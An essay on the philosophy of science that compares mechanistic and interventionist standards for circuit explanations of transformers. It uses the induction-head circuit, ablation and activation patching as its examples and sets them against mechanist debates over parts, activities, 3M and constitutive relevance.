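# Must a circuit explanation identify parts and what they do? Mechanistic and causal standards for explaining transformers

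## What does a circuit explanation say about a transformer?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One of its main products is the circuit explanation, which attributes a particular behaviour to a few of a language network's many small computing units and the connections between them. An example of such a behaviour is continuing a phrase that has already appeared in the text.

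Researchers agree more on the form of a circuit explanation than on its content. Many philosophers of mechanism hold that an explanation must identify working parts and state what each part does, as a physiologist explains a heartbeat by saying which muscle contracts and which valve opens. A weaker standard requires only that the chosen units correspond to something that, when altered, changes the behaviour as predicted. An experiment can show that an explanation meets the weaker standard without showing whether it meets the stronger one, so it matters which standard a circuit explanation claims to meet.

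### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language systems. It takes a text and predicts what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network then converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) called its embedding.

From then on, every position in the text carries a running vector, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. They treated it as a communication channel that computes nothing itself. Layers exchange information by adding to it ("writing") and taking input from it ("reading").

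Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight, or attention, that position receives. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, and writes the result at the current position. Different weight matrices determine where the head takes information from and what information it moves. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, passing the vector there through a nonlinear function and adding the result to the stream.

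Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the layer's attention heads have written to it. Repeated over all layers, the formula makes the final stream a plain sum: the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP layer has written. A last matrix converts this sum into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the network turns them into probabilities. Since the sum is a sum, an investigator can work out how much each component added directly to the logit of a given token. The indirect effects are harder to trace, because what a late component writes depends on what earlier ones wrote.

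A network's computational graph has a node for every component and an arrow wherever the output of one can reach the input of another. It has no loops, since information runs forward through the layers, and it is very dense, because anything written to the stream stays available to all later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and arrows. In this definition, nodes can be components, such as heads and MLP layers, or features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to a concept. Arrows stand for the flow of information, and the nodes and arrows jointly contribute to some computation or behaviour.

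Researchers first defined circuits as connections between features, and later extended the idea to include nodes that are the outputs of whole components (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Some researchers look for a small set of heads and MLP layers that can reproduce a behaviour across a dataset. One much-studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification, which picks the right name to finish a sentence. Other researchers trace how features lead to the output on a single prompt.

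### The induction circuit

The standard first example comes from Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2021 studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In the two-layer models, they found pairs of attention heads that together continue a repeated sequence by raising the probability of B after "A B ... A".

Rai and colleagues illustrate this with the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", in which "D", "urs" and "ley" are separate tokens and the correct continuation is "urs". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes the earlier token's identity into the stream at the later position. The stream at "urs" then records that the preceding token was "D". In the second layer, an induction head at the final position forms its query from the current token, "D", and its keys from the records the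 previous-token head wrote. The query matches the key at "urs" best, so the induction head attends there and copies "urs" into the stream at the final position, which raises the logit for "urs".

The weights show why this works. Write $e(x)$ for the embedding of a token $x$, let $x_t$ be the current token, and let $x_{s-1}$ be the token just before some earlier position $s$. The score that the induction head gives to position $s$ then contains a term of the form

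$$e(x_t)^\top\, W\, e(x_{s-1}),$$

where $W$ combines weights from both heads. If $W$ yields large values when the two tokens are the same, the head attends to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, since the earlier head acts on the later one through its keys.

Elhage and colleagues checked their account of induction heads in two ways. First, they fed the network a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow which was no help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, they examined the eigenvalues of the matrices that do the matching and copying. Positive eigenvalues roughly indicate that a matrix maps vectors back towards themselves, as a matching or copying matrix should, and the induction heads stood out for having strongly positive eigenvalues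 in both matrices. They did not regard the eigenvalues as proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

Less than three months later, in March 2022, the same research group made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a network's predictions as it gets more text to work from (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Across 34 transformers, this difference jumped early in training, from under 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to about 0.4, during the same period that induction heads formed. One-layer networks, which cannot build the two-step circuit, showed almost no jump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single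 layer could mix each position's key with the key before it, the jump appeared in one-layer networks too. In small networks without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no removal experiments for their largest networks, and they called that part of the evidence correlational.

Olsson and colleagues also had to redefine "induction head" to study networks with MLP layers, because the weights of such networks are much harder to read. They defined it as a head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that should come next if the pattern repeats (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Some heads that fit this definition also did other things. One head in a 40-layer network scored 0.85 for prefix matching and only 0.20 for copying, and on suitable text it linked words to their translations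 in English, French and German.

Later research has narrowed the 2022 hypothesis. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed heads from 12 language networks to test their role in few-shot learning, in which a network picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They found that few-shot learning depends mainly on "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. The dependence was strongest in the larger networks. Many of these heads started as induction heads and changed during training. The result makes induction heads unlikely to be the main source of few-shot learning in large networks. It does not flatly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who deliberately measured falling prediction error instead of few-shot performance.

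The term "induction head" has since been applied more widely. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads" whose outputs behave much like function vectors. The theory of the original two-step circuit has also become more exact. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement it. They proved that, in a simplified task and architecture, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's appearance.

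### Ablation and activation patching

Most evidence about circuits comes from interfering with a network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's normal contribution by replacing its output with something uninformative while the network processes a text, then letting the rest of the computation continue. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. If $M$ measures the behaviour, for instance by the logit of "urs", the effect of ablating a component is $M$ in the normal run minus $M$ in the altered run. Investigators can ablate one head, a group of heads, or everything outside a proposed circuit.

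Activation patching takes a component's output from a run on one text and inserts it into a run on another. Suppose the first text is the Dursley sentence, and the second has a different token, say "ov", after the earlier "D". The investigator runs the network on both texts, saves the induction head's output on the second, and inserts it into the run on the first. Researchers often report the result as a fraction, which is the change caused by the insertion divided by the full difference between the two normal runs. If the logit for "ov" minus the logit for "urs" is −2 in the first run and 4 in the second, and the insertion moves the first run from −2 to 1, the fraction is 3/6, or one half. Barez and colleagues point out that this fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the two normal runs barely differ.

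### Three claims about one head

Someone who includes the induction head in a circuit for "A B ... A" could be making any of at least three claims about it, some stronger than others.

1. *The difference claim.* The head makes a difference to the prediction. If its output changes or disappears, the probability of B changes.
2. *The variable claim.* The head's output corresponds to a variable in an algorithm, and the network preserves that algorithm's causal relations. Setting the variable to a new value in the algorithm, and making the corresponding change in the network, lead to matching results.
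3. *The activity claim.* The head is a part of the mechanism, and its job is to match and copy: it compares the current token with the stored records of preceding tokens, and copies the token at the place where they agree.

The variable claim presupposes an algorithm. A simple one finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, sets $v$ to the token that came after it, and predicts $v$. The claim is that the induction head's output at the final position plays the role of $v$. Changing $v$ from "urs" to "ov" changes the algorithm's prediction to "ov". If the claim is true, transplanting the head's output from a text where "ov" came after the earlier "D" must also change the network's prediction to "ov". Editing the text so that a different token follows the earlier "D" changes $v$, so it must change the head's output accordingly. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of such correspondences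 between an algorithm and a network.

All this is a stronger claim than that the head makes a difference. Suppose a head writes the same vector for every text, and later layers work properly only when that vector is present. Replacing the head's output with zero may then collapse the prediction of "urs", so the difference claim is true. But the variable claim is false, because the output carries no information about which token followed "D". Transplanting the head's output from any other text changes nothing, since the output is the same there.

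The step from the variable claim to the activity claim can also fail. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2, a language network that OpenAI released in 2019, use a different method, which they call pointer arithmetic. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies the position of that occurrence to the current place in the text. The later head shifts the position forward by one, attends there, and copies what it finds. Its output still plays the role of $v$, and transplanting that output should still change the prediction as the three-step algorithm requires. But the later head compares no tokens, because the earlier head has already done the matching. An explanation that credited the later head with matching tokens would therefore describe the algorithm correctly but assign one of its steps to the wrong head.

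A defender of the variable claim can reply that the algorithm was too coarse. Adding a variable for what passes between the two heads, which is a preceding token in one network and a position in the other, would distinguish the two methods. This is a good reason to prefer finer algorithms, but the variable claim alone does not specify how fine the algorithm must be. It also does not require each variable to correspond to a single component. Several heads might each contribute part of the push towards "urs", so that only their sum corresponds to $v$. The algorithm would still match the network, though no single head would be responsible for finding and copying the answer.

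The 2022 behavioural definition does not close the gap either. The later head in GPT-2 can meet it, since "prefix matching" there means attending to the right token, however the head does so. Because the test uses random sequences, a head could also pass it without contributing to another behaviour under study. It would then have an identifiable activity without being part of the mechanism for that behaviour.

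### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Readers cannot tell what an explanation claims from the label "mechanistic interpretability" alone. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who coined it around 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from methods that only highlight the influential parts of an input. They identify four current uses. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning functions that turn some variables into others. The broad technical sense covers any description of a network's internals. The other two senses are cultural, and refer either to work by members of a particular research community or to interpretability research in general.

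Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention a stricter proposal to reserve the word for a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone don't meet that standard, because a full account would also have to explain how the network recognises that the text contains a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to the final prediction.

The narrow technical sense fits the variable claim closely, since both concern functions between variables. None of the four senses meets the standard set by philosophers of mechanism, most explicitly in Kaplan and Craver's 3M constraint on how explanatory models must map onto mechanisms. Rai and colleagues adopt the broad technical sense, under which even a purely correlational study of attention patterns counts as mechanistic. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come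 much nearer to the activity claim. They describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into components, then forming and testing hypotheses about the functional role of each. They also warn that networks do not naturally divide along architectural lines, and that single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. If so, a head may be the wrong unit to assign a function to.

Barez and colleagues include both standards in their survey. By their definition, a subgraph can count as a circuit before anyone has worked out what its nodes do. But in their chapter on evaluation, they write that a circuit made of heads and MLP layers "should test and explain each node's role".

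## What does mechanistic explanation require of a mapping?

The demand that an explanation give each node's role is older than transformers. Philosophers of science developed it from the 1990s onwards, mostly by studying how biologists explain processes like the firing of a neuron or the making of a protein. They were arguing against the covering-law account, on which scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the circumstances. That account counts some deductions as explanations when they are not. For example, one can use the laws of optics to deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. These philosophers, known as the "new mechanists", argued that explanations should describe working parts instead of citing general laws.

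### Entities and activities

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) gave the best-known definition of a mechanism: entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a set-up to a finishing state. Entities are things, such as the ion channels in a neuron's membrane, and activities are what they do, such as opening. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation.

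Many mechanists later found these definitions too narrow, since some mechanisms work only once and some serve no function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the minimal definition that most now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. The entry points out that "part", "activity" and "responsible for" can be read in lax or demanding ways. The minimal definition therefore doesn't settle how much a circuit explanation must include.

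The induction circuit fits this account easily. The phenomenon is the raised probability of B after "A B ... A". The entities are the previous-token head and the induction head, and their activities are recording the preceding token, matching, and copying. The organisation includes the order of the layers and the route by which the previous-token head's output enters the induction head's keys. Because a mechanism is always a mechanism of some phenomenon, the phenomenon also determines which parts belong to it.

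Many mechanists call a working part a "component" and an arbitrary chunk a "piece". In interpretability, however, a component is any unit a circuit could contain, whether or not it contributes to the behaviour, so "part" is the safer word for a unit that does contribute.

Activities are harder to define than entities. Craver, in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), argues that an activity is more than a pairing of inputs with outputs. A rooster's crowing is paired with the sunrise, and the pairing even supports a claim about unobserved cases, that if the rooster were crowing, dawn would be coming. But making a rooster crow does not bring on the dawn. Craver therefore understands activities partly in terms of manipulation. If an activity connects X to Y, changing X should be a way of changing Y.

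A generalization can pass the manipulation test without giving a mechanistic explanation. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from water to glass, and it passes the test because one can change that angle by changing the angle at which the light arrives. Craver still regards the law as mere description if the question is why light bends at all, because it leaves out the mechanism. Similarly, the finding that an induction head's output changes whenever the token after the earlier "D" changes is causal knowledge about the head, but it does not explain how the head finds the token.

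Craver also warns against filler terms, verbs such as "activate", "encode", "process" and "represent" that stand in for an activity without specifying it. They are harmless unless people forget that they are placeholders. "Channel" used to be a filler term too. The physiologist Bertil Hille recalls that at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. The claim "This head encodes the subject of the sentence" is in much the same position today. "This head attends to the token that followed the earlier 'D' and copies it" is more definite and easier to refute.

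### How independent must a part be?

On the most permissive view, a part is whatever makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon. One first identifies a unit of activity, then counts whatever performs it as a part. Herbert Simon's near-decomposability is more demanding because it requires interactions within a part to be stronger than those between parts. Woodward wants parts to be modular, so that the behavior of each can be changed without changing that of the others.

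Glennan went further in 1996, writing that parts must have "a kind of robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism" and that it should be possible in principle to take a part out and study it in another context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that this requirement may be too strong even for biology, where some parts of biochemical mechanisms exist only briefly.

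An attention head meets Glennan's demand in one sense and fails it in another. Anyone can copy a head's weight matrices out of a network and study them as a function from vectors to vectors. But its job as an induction head depends on an earlier head having written records in a form that its key matrix can pick up. In a different network, the same weights might match nothing in particular. Read strictly, Glennan's demand would rule out many of the jobs that researchers assign to heads.

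Near-decomposability is also hard to apply, because all components share one residual stream. The permissive view suits transformers best, because it lets a part consist of several heads, or of one direction in the stream, as long as it does something definite. This helps if Sharkey and colleagues are right that single heads often respond to several unrelated things. But the permissive view identifies parts almost entirely by what they do, so without an account of what a group of heads does, we have no basis for calling it a part.

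### The 3M constraint

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver turned the mechanist picture into a condition on explanatory models. They called it the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint, or 3M, and proposed it for cognitive and systems neuroscience. It has two clauses:

1. The variables in the model correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon.
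2. The dependencies that the model posits among these variables correspond to causal relations among the components of the mechanism.

The contrast is with a phenomenal model, which describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, and whatever modulates them, but not its internal causal structure.

One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is the difference-of-Gaussians model of how cells in the visual system respond to light. Many cells in the retina respond strongly to a small spot of light at the centre of their patch of the visual field, while light further out suppresses them. A wide bell curve subtracted from a narrow one has this shape:

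$$R(x) = A_c\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_c^2} - A_s\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma_s^2}, \qquad \sigma_s > \sigma_c,$$

where $x$ is the spot's distance from the centre. With $A_c = 10$, $\sigma_c = 1$, $A_s = 3$ and $\sigma_s = 3$, a spot at the centre gives a response of 7, and a spot at distance 3 gives about −1.7.

The formula can fit recorded responses very well without showing what produces them. The two curves might be just a convenient way to draw one line, and another function of nearly the same shape would then do as well. The model starts to explain the responses once its terms map onto the retina. Suppose the narrow curve stands for excitation from receptors near the centre, and the wide curve for suppression through cells that collect signals from a larger area. Then the subtraction stands for a real interaction, and the model, unlike curve-fitting alone, predicts that silencing the cells that carry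 the suppression should remove the wide curve and leave the narrow one.

Craver's own main case is more intricate. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published an equation for the total current across a neuron's membrane during an action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which neurons signal:

$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h\,(V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l).$$

The terms stand for charge stored on the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. The equation predicts the pulse's shape, speed and threshold. But Hodgkin and Huxley denied that this success was evidence for any particular mechanism. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ control how easily ions cross the membrane, and one can interpret $m^3h$ as the probability that three "activation" particles have moved into place and no "inactivation" particle is blocking the way. They had no evidence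 for such particles, and thought that quite different equations would probably have predicted the pulse equally well. Researchers identified the mechanism later, when they isolated the protein channels in the membrane and learned how these open and close.

For Craver, some of the equation's variables stand for things that physiologists already knew to be at work, such as ionic currents, whereas $n$, $m$ and $h$ merely reproduced the right curve. So a model can map onto a mechanism in some places and not in others, and one has to check each variable.

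The first clause of 3M allows variables to correspond to properties and organisational features of a mechanism as well as to its components, so 3M does not require a separate part for each variable. Membrane voltage, for example, is a property that depends on many ions at once. Two variables may therefore describe the same part, and one variable may describe an arrangement of many parts. If five heads each add a little to the logit of "urs", a variable for their total could satisfy the first clause as a property of the mechanism.

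This brings 3M closer to the variable claim about the induction head than the mechanists' talk of parts and activities suggests. But 3M still requires the property to belong to a mechanism, and its second clause refers to causal relations among that mechanism's *components*. Someone who maps a variable to the sum of five heads' outputs must still be able to say that these heads are parts of what produces the behaviour. How much 3M requires therefore depends on how strict one is about what counts as a part. Some philosophers deny that explanations need to satisfy 3M at all, and others have proposed a looser version, 3M++.

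According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, 3M does not imply that a more detailed model is always better, although critics have often read it that way. Kaplan wrote in 2011 that the constraint does not deny the importance of idealised and abstract models. In 2020, Craver and Kaplan summed up their position as "some details are necessary". They described an ideal of completeness, in which a model, or a family of models, gives all the relevant facts about a mechanism and no irrelevant ones, but they did not hold that a model short of this ideal fails to explain.

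A three-step description of induction can therefore satisfy 3M while leaving out almost everything about the weights, but 3M excludes descriptions of steps that the network does not take. Mechanists distinguish a "how-possibly" model, which describes a way the phenomenon could come about, from a "how-actually" model, which describes the way it does. An account on which the later head matches tokens is a how-possibly model until someone checks the network. That account is false for the GPT-2 heads that appear to work by pointer arithmetic instead.

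Craver defends the whole approach as useful because a model of the mechanism lets its user predict how the system would behave under more kinds of change than a phenomenal model does, including changes that break the regularity the phenomenal model relies on. Since this defence values naming parts for the prediction and control it allows, a rival could challenge it by matching the predictions without naming the parts.

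### Which components belong to the mechanism?

Some parts of a system don't belong to the mechanism for a given behaviour, such as the DNA in a neuron or many of the heads in a transformer. Mechanists call the activities that do belong to it constitutively relevant to the behaviour. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test for constitutive relevance. A component's activity is relevant to the behaviour of a whole if the component is part of the whole, some change to the component's activity changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the component's activity.

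The standard example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Disabling a sensory neuron called ALML interferes with the retreat, and stimulating the neuron can set it off. An experimenter can also tap the worm's head and record the neuron firing as the worm reverses. These two kinds of test guard against different mistakes. Performing a mental task increases blood flow in the brain, but preventing the increase does not stop people from performing the task, so Craver concluded that the blood flow is not part of the mechanism.

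Baumgartner and Gebharter objected in 2016 that the test is incoherent. Craver had borrowed Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention, which changes a cause without affecting the supposed effect by any other route. Nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to test its effect on its parts. The worm's retreat consists of its neurons firing and its muscles contracting, so whatever changes the retreat also directly changes some of those activities. Nor can the change in the retreat cause the neuron to change, because a whole does not cause its own parts. In David Lewis's example, my speaking a whole sentence does not cause my speaking the first half of it.

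In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich concede that interventions on wholes with respect to their parts make no sense, and deny that experimenters perform them. They build on Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2018) and treat the behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output. In the worm, the input is the tap and the output is the backward movement. What looks like an intervention on the whole is then an ordinary intervention on the input, which comes before the neuron's firing and can cause it. Their revised test has four conditions, which together suffice for relevance:

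1. When the experimenter supplies the input but inhibits the component's activity, the output changes or fails to appear.
2. When the experimenter stimulates the component's activity, the output appears.
3. When the experimenter supplies the input and the output follows, the component's activity occurs too.
4. The activity is of the same kind in all these experiments, and its values fall in overlapping ranges.

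The last condition, matching, rules out some tempting errors. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in an oscillating burst, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second. The experimenter may describe the neuron as "activated" in both cases, but its activity differs. Strong enough stimulation can even kill the neuron, which brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot do.

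Craver and colleagues combine the test with a claim about what constitutive relevance is. They hold that an activity belongs to a mechanism if it is causally between the input and the output, meaning that the input helps to produce the activity and the activity helps to produce the output.

### What causal betweenness implies for attention heads

Attention heads are natural candidates for causal intermediates, because the text affects what a head writes, and what it writes can affect the logits. But this is true of nearly every head. If we define the behaviour only as producing a prediction from text, almost the entire network lies causally between the two. The view becomes informative only when we specify the input and output narrowly. For example, the input could be a repeat of "D" after an earlier "D urs", and the output the resulting rise in the logit of "urs".

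Matching then matters because setting a head's output to zero, or to ten times its usual size, may put the network in a state that no ordinary text produces. As with the dead neuron, the result would be a true causal finding about a range in which the mechanism never operates.

An investigator can meet the first three conditions without saying what the head does, since "writes this vector" would be enough to name its activity. Matching, however, requires judging that two activities are of the same kind, and Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of kinds of activity. An investigator can measure how far apart two output vectors are, but whether the difference matters depends on what later components read from them, and working that out takes at least a partial account of what the head does.

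Failing the test does not show that a head is irrelevant. Craver and colleagues give two examples of relevant parts that fail it. A person with two kidneys can lose one without any change in the concentration of the blood plasma, because the other takes over. A bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the pedal spindle, belongs to the drive mechanism although pedalling does not change it and nobody can propel the bicycle by stimulating it.

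The variable claim is false of a head that always writes the same vector. But if later layers depend on that head, it could still be a part of the mechanism, by the same reasoning as for the bracket, so a part need not correspond to any variable in the algorithm.

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that the revised theory still has a problem. If things as inert as the bracket are constituents, there is no principled way to exclude gravity or the friction of the road, since the theory no longer requires a constituent to lie inside some larger object. Transformers raise a similar problem, because every behaviour also depends on the rescaling steps and on the matrix that turns the final stream into logits.

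They also construct a system that meets all four conditions even though the component never carries any influence from input to output. The input can reach the output either through the component or by a route that bypasses it, and the background conditions vary.

| Background | Does the input affect the component? | Does the component affect the output? | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
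| 1 | No, it is active regardless | Yes, together with the other route | Inhibiting the component stops the output |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulating the component produces the output |
| 3 | Yes | No, the other route suffices | The input activates the component, and the output follows |

Each experiment succeeds in its own background, but the input does not act on the output through the component in any single background. An interpretability researcher could run into this problem by ablating a head on one set of texts, patching it on another and recording its activity on a third.

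The example refutes the four conditions as written, but the repair looks simple. In this case, it is enough to run all the experiments in the same background and include a control run without the input. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a more general test, which is to keep the background stable, hold the other route fixed, and check whether changing the input still changes the output.

Their complaint about excluding components is more serious for circuit research. A circuit explanation names the heads that belong to the circuit and implies that the others do not. Craver's 2007 version allowed researchers to infer that a component is irrelevant when neither direction of manipulation has any effect. The 2021 version offers only a sufficient condition for relevance, so a researcher who leaves out a head because it failed one of the experiments needs a further argument.

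Baumgartner and Casini also argue that constitutive explanation, on the new theory, is just a kind of causal explanation. *Rethinking Interlevel Experiments* similarly concludes that the theory escapes incoherence by reducing constitution to causal mediation. This may be no great loss for transformers, because a circuit is already a set of causal intermediates, and researchers can intervene on them without worrying about wholes that cause their parts. But if both critiques are right, a mechanist who accepts the 2021 theory can no longer claim that belonging to a mechanism is more than having a certain causal position. The mechanist and the defender of the variable claim would then disagree only about whether an explanation must also specify what each intermediate does.

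### Quarter-neurons

A different objection is that mechanists have never said which parts are the right ones. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, asks how a neuron comes to release neurotransmitter at one end when it receives neurotransmitter at the other. The textbook answer describes receptors, ion channels, a spreading wave of depolarisation and vesicles that fuse with the membrane. Her rival answer divides the neuron into four chunks of equal length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first quarter, each quarter changes the next, and the fourth releases neurotransmitter.

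The rival story has organised parts, and every step in it is true and causal. It is still a hopeless explanation, and Franklin-Hall argues that none of the mechanists' published criteria excludes it. Craver requires real parts to be detectable by several independent methods, useful for manipulating other things, present under normal conditions, and stable in their properties. Instruments can detect the properties of a quarter-neuron as well as those of a channel, manipulating one quarter can affect the next, quarters exist in healthy cells, and their relevant properties are about as stable as the behaviour they underlie.

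Requiring the *most* stable parts would not help, because it would select the basic entities of physics rather than proteins. Mutual manipulability fails too, because even a quarter of a neuron meets that criterion. Altering the quarter changes what the neuron releases, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes every quarter. A mechanist could instead use whatever parts scientists in the field accept, but Franklin-Hall replies that this only describes what scientists do and doesn't justify it.

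A transformer is easy to divide into arbitrary parts, the equivalent of quarter-neurons. If we split a 40-layer network into four blocks of ten layers, each block has real causal effects on the next. Splitting the heads of a layer into two halves also gives groups with real effects. Researchers usually avoid such divisions by using heads and MLP layers as their units, since these are the units in the network's code. This is close to the answer Franklin-Hall rejects, except that it relies on engineers' divisions rather than biologists'. The answer is weaker here than in biology, because what a network learns in training need not follow the divisions in its code.

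The best reply starts from Craver's point that explanations are valuable because they answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, prevents action potentials. The channel account explains why, whereas the quarter-neuron account does not include sodium channels among its parts. Craver also insists that a full description of a phenomenon includes its by-products and the conditions that inhibit or modulate it. The more of these an explanation has to cover, the worse the quarter-neuron account does. Also, "changes state" is a filler term. If a part must have a definite activity, a quarter-neuron does not qualify, because it has at best several unrelated ones.

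This reply deals with the quarters but doesn't fully answer the objection. Counting answered questions favours finer parts over coarser ones, so without some other limit it favours dividing a system all the way down to atoms. It also can't decide between two equally fine ways of dividing the same system when they answer the same questions. The appeal to definite activities is incomplete too, because, as Franklin-Hall notes, defenders of activities say that no general account separates the productive ones from the rest. The reply does support comparing explanations. An account in terms of two heads is better than an account in terms of two blocks of layers if it correctly predicts more of what happens when someone changes the text or the network, though this doesn't prove that heads are the right parts.

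### Mechanism applied to neural networks

Some philosophers have applied the mechanist account directly to artificial networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues describe the field as an attempt to uncover the causal mechanisms inside networks, and argue that philosophers should help clarify its concepts and methods. Their description is compatible with either standard, because "causal mechanism" covers both the variable claim and the activity claim.

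Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to the activity claim. They argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how the trained system works as a whole, and that researchers should borrow the life sciences' coordinated strategies for discovering functional organisation, meaning what the parts do and how they work together. These strategies can guide a researcher towards parts and activities, but they don't settle how exactly the final account must match the network to succeed as an explanation.

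In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), Rabiza describes a procedure with three steps. Decomposition divides the system into functionally relevant components, localisation finds out what each one does, and recomposition shows how they produce the behaviour together. His candidates for components include neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation. These overlap, since a layer contains many neurons and a pattern of activation can extend across several layers. Two researchers could therefore follow the procedure on the same network and list different parts, even if all their causal claims about those parts were true.

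## Why might causal significance be enough?

Perhaps identifying parts matters less than mechanists think. Several philosophers have argued that an explanation can succeed without identifying them, though they disagree about what it needs instead.

### Explaining by intervention

In James Woodward's interventionism, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have changed if someone had intervened on the factors it depends on. Woodward argued in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) that such an explanation needs an invariant generalisation, one that continues to hold under certain kinds of change.

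The ideal gas law is a simple case. In a sealed, rigid container, the pressure of a gas is proportional to its absolute temperature, so heating it from 300 to 360 kelvin raises the pressure by a fifth. The law can also be used to calculate what the pressure would have been at 330 kelvin, or without heating. Interventionists count this as explaining the rise, even though the law makes no reference to molecules. Snell's law, which Craver classed as mere description, similarly explains why light left the water's surface at one angle instead of another.

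Mechanists accept much of this. Kaplan and Craver rely on Woodward's theory to define causal relations, as Ross points out in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015). But they don't accept that a dependence between input and output explains a behaviour if it leaves out everything in between. They can appeal to Wesley Salmon's distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, between etiological explanations, which give the causes that led up to an event, and constitutive explanations, which give what underlies it. If heating a gas raises its pressure, the heating is the etiological explanation of the rise. A constitutive explanation of why the pressure depends on temperature would involve molecules hitting the walls.

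Woodward himself asks for more when the subject is a mechanism. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, proposed four conditions that any acceptable model of a mechanism must meet:

1. The model describes an organised set of parts.
2. For each part, a generalisation that is invariant under interventions describes its behaviour.
3. It is possible to change each of these generalisations independently of the others.
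4. The model lets us see how, because of the first three conditions, the overall output will vary when someone manipulates the input to a part or changes the part itself.

Woodward's account allows explanations without parts, but it requires parts in a model of a mechanism. Even for mechanisms, he has no separate category of activities, because the generalisation already covers what a part does. He objects, among other things, that naming an activity doesn't show whether it is relevant to the outcome. For example, a head may be copying something even if that copying isn't what raised the logit of "urs". Defenders of activities reply that counterfactual accounts concentrate on what might have happened and neglect what actually happened.

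The third condition is modularity. Cartwright notes that experimenters can easily study a system if they can vary one cause while holding the others fixed, and she lists Woodward among those who think all causal systems are modular. The convenience of modular systems isn't evidence that all systems are modular, but the heads in a standard transformer do meet the condition. Each head has its own weights, so editing one doesn't change the rule by which any other turns inputs into outputs. Later heads may write different vectors after the edit, but only because they receive different inputs.

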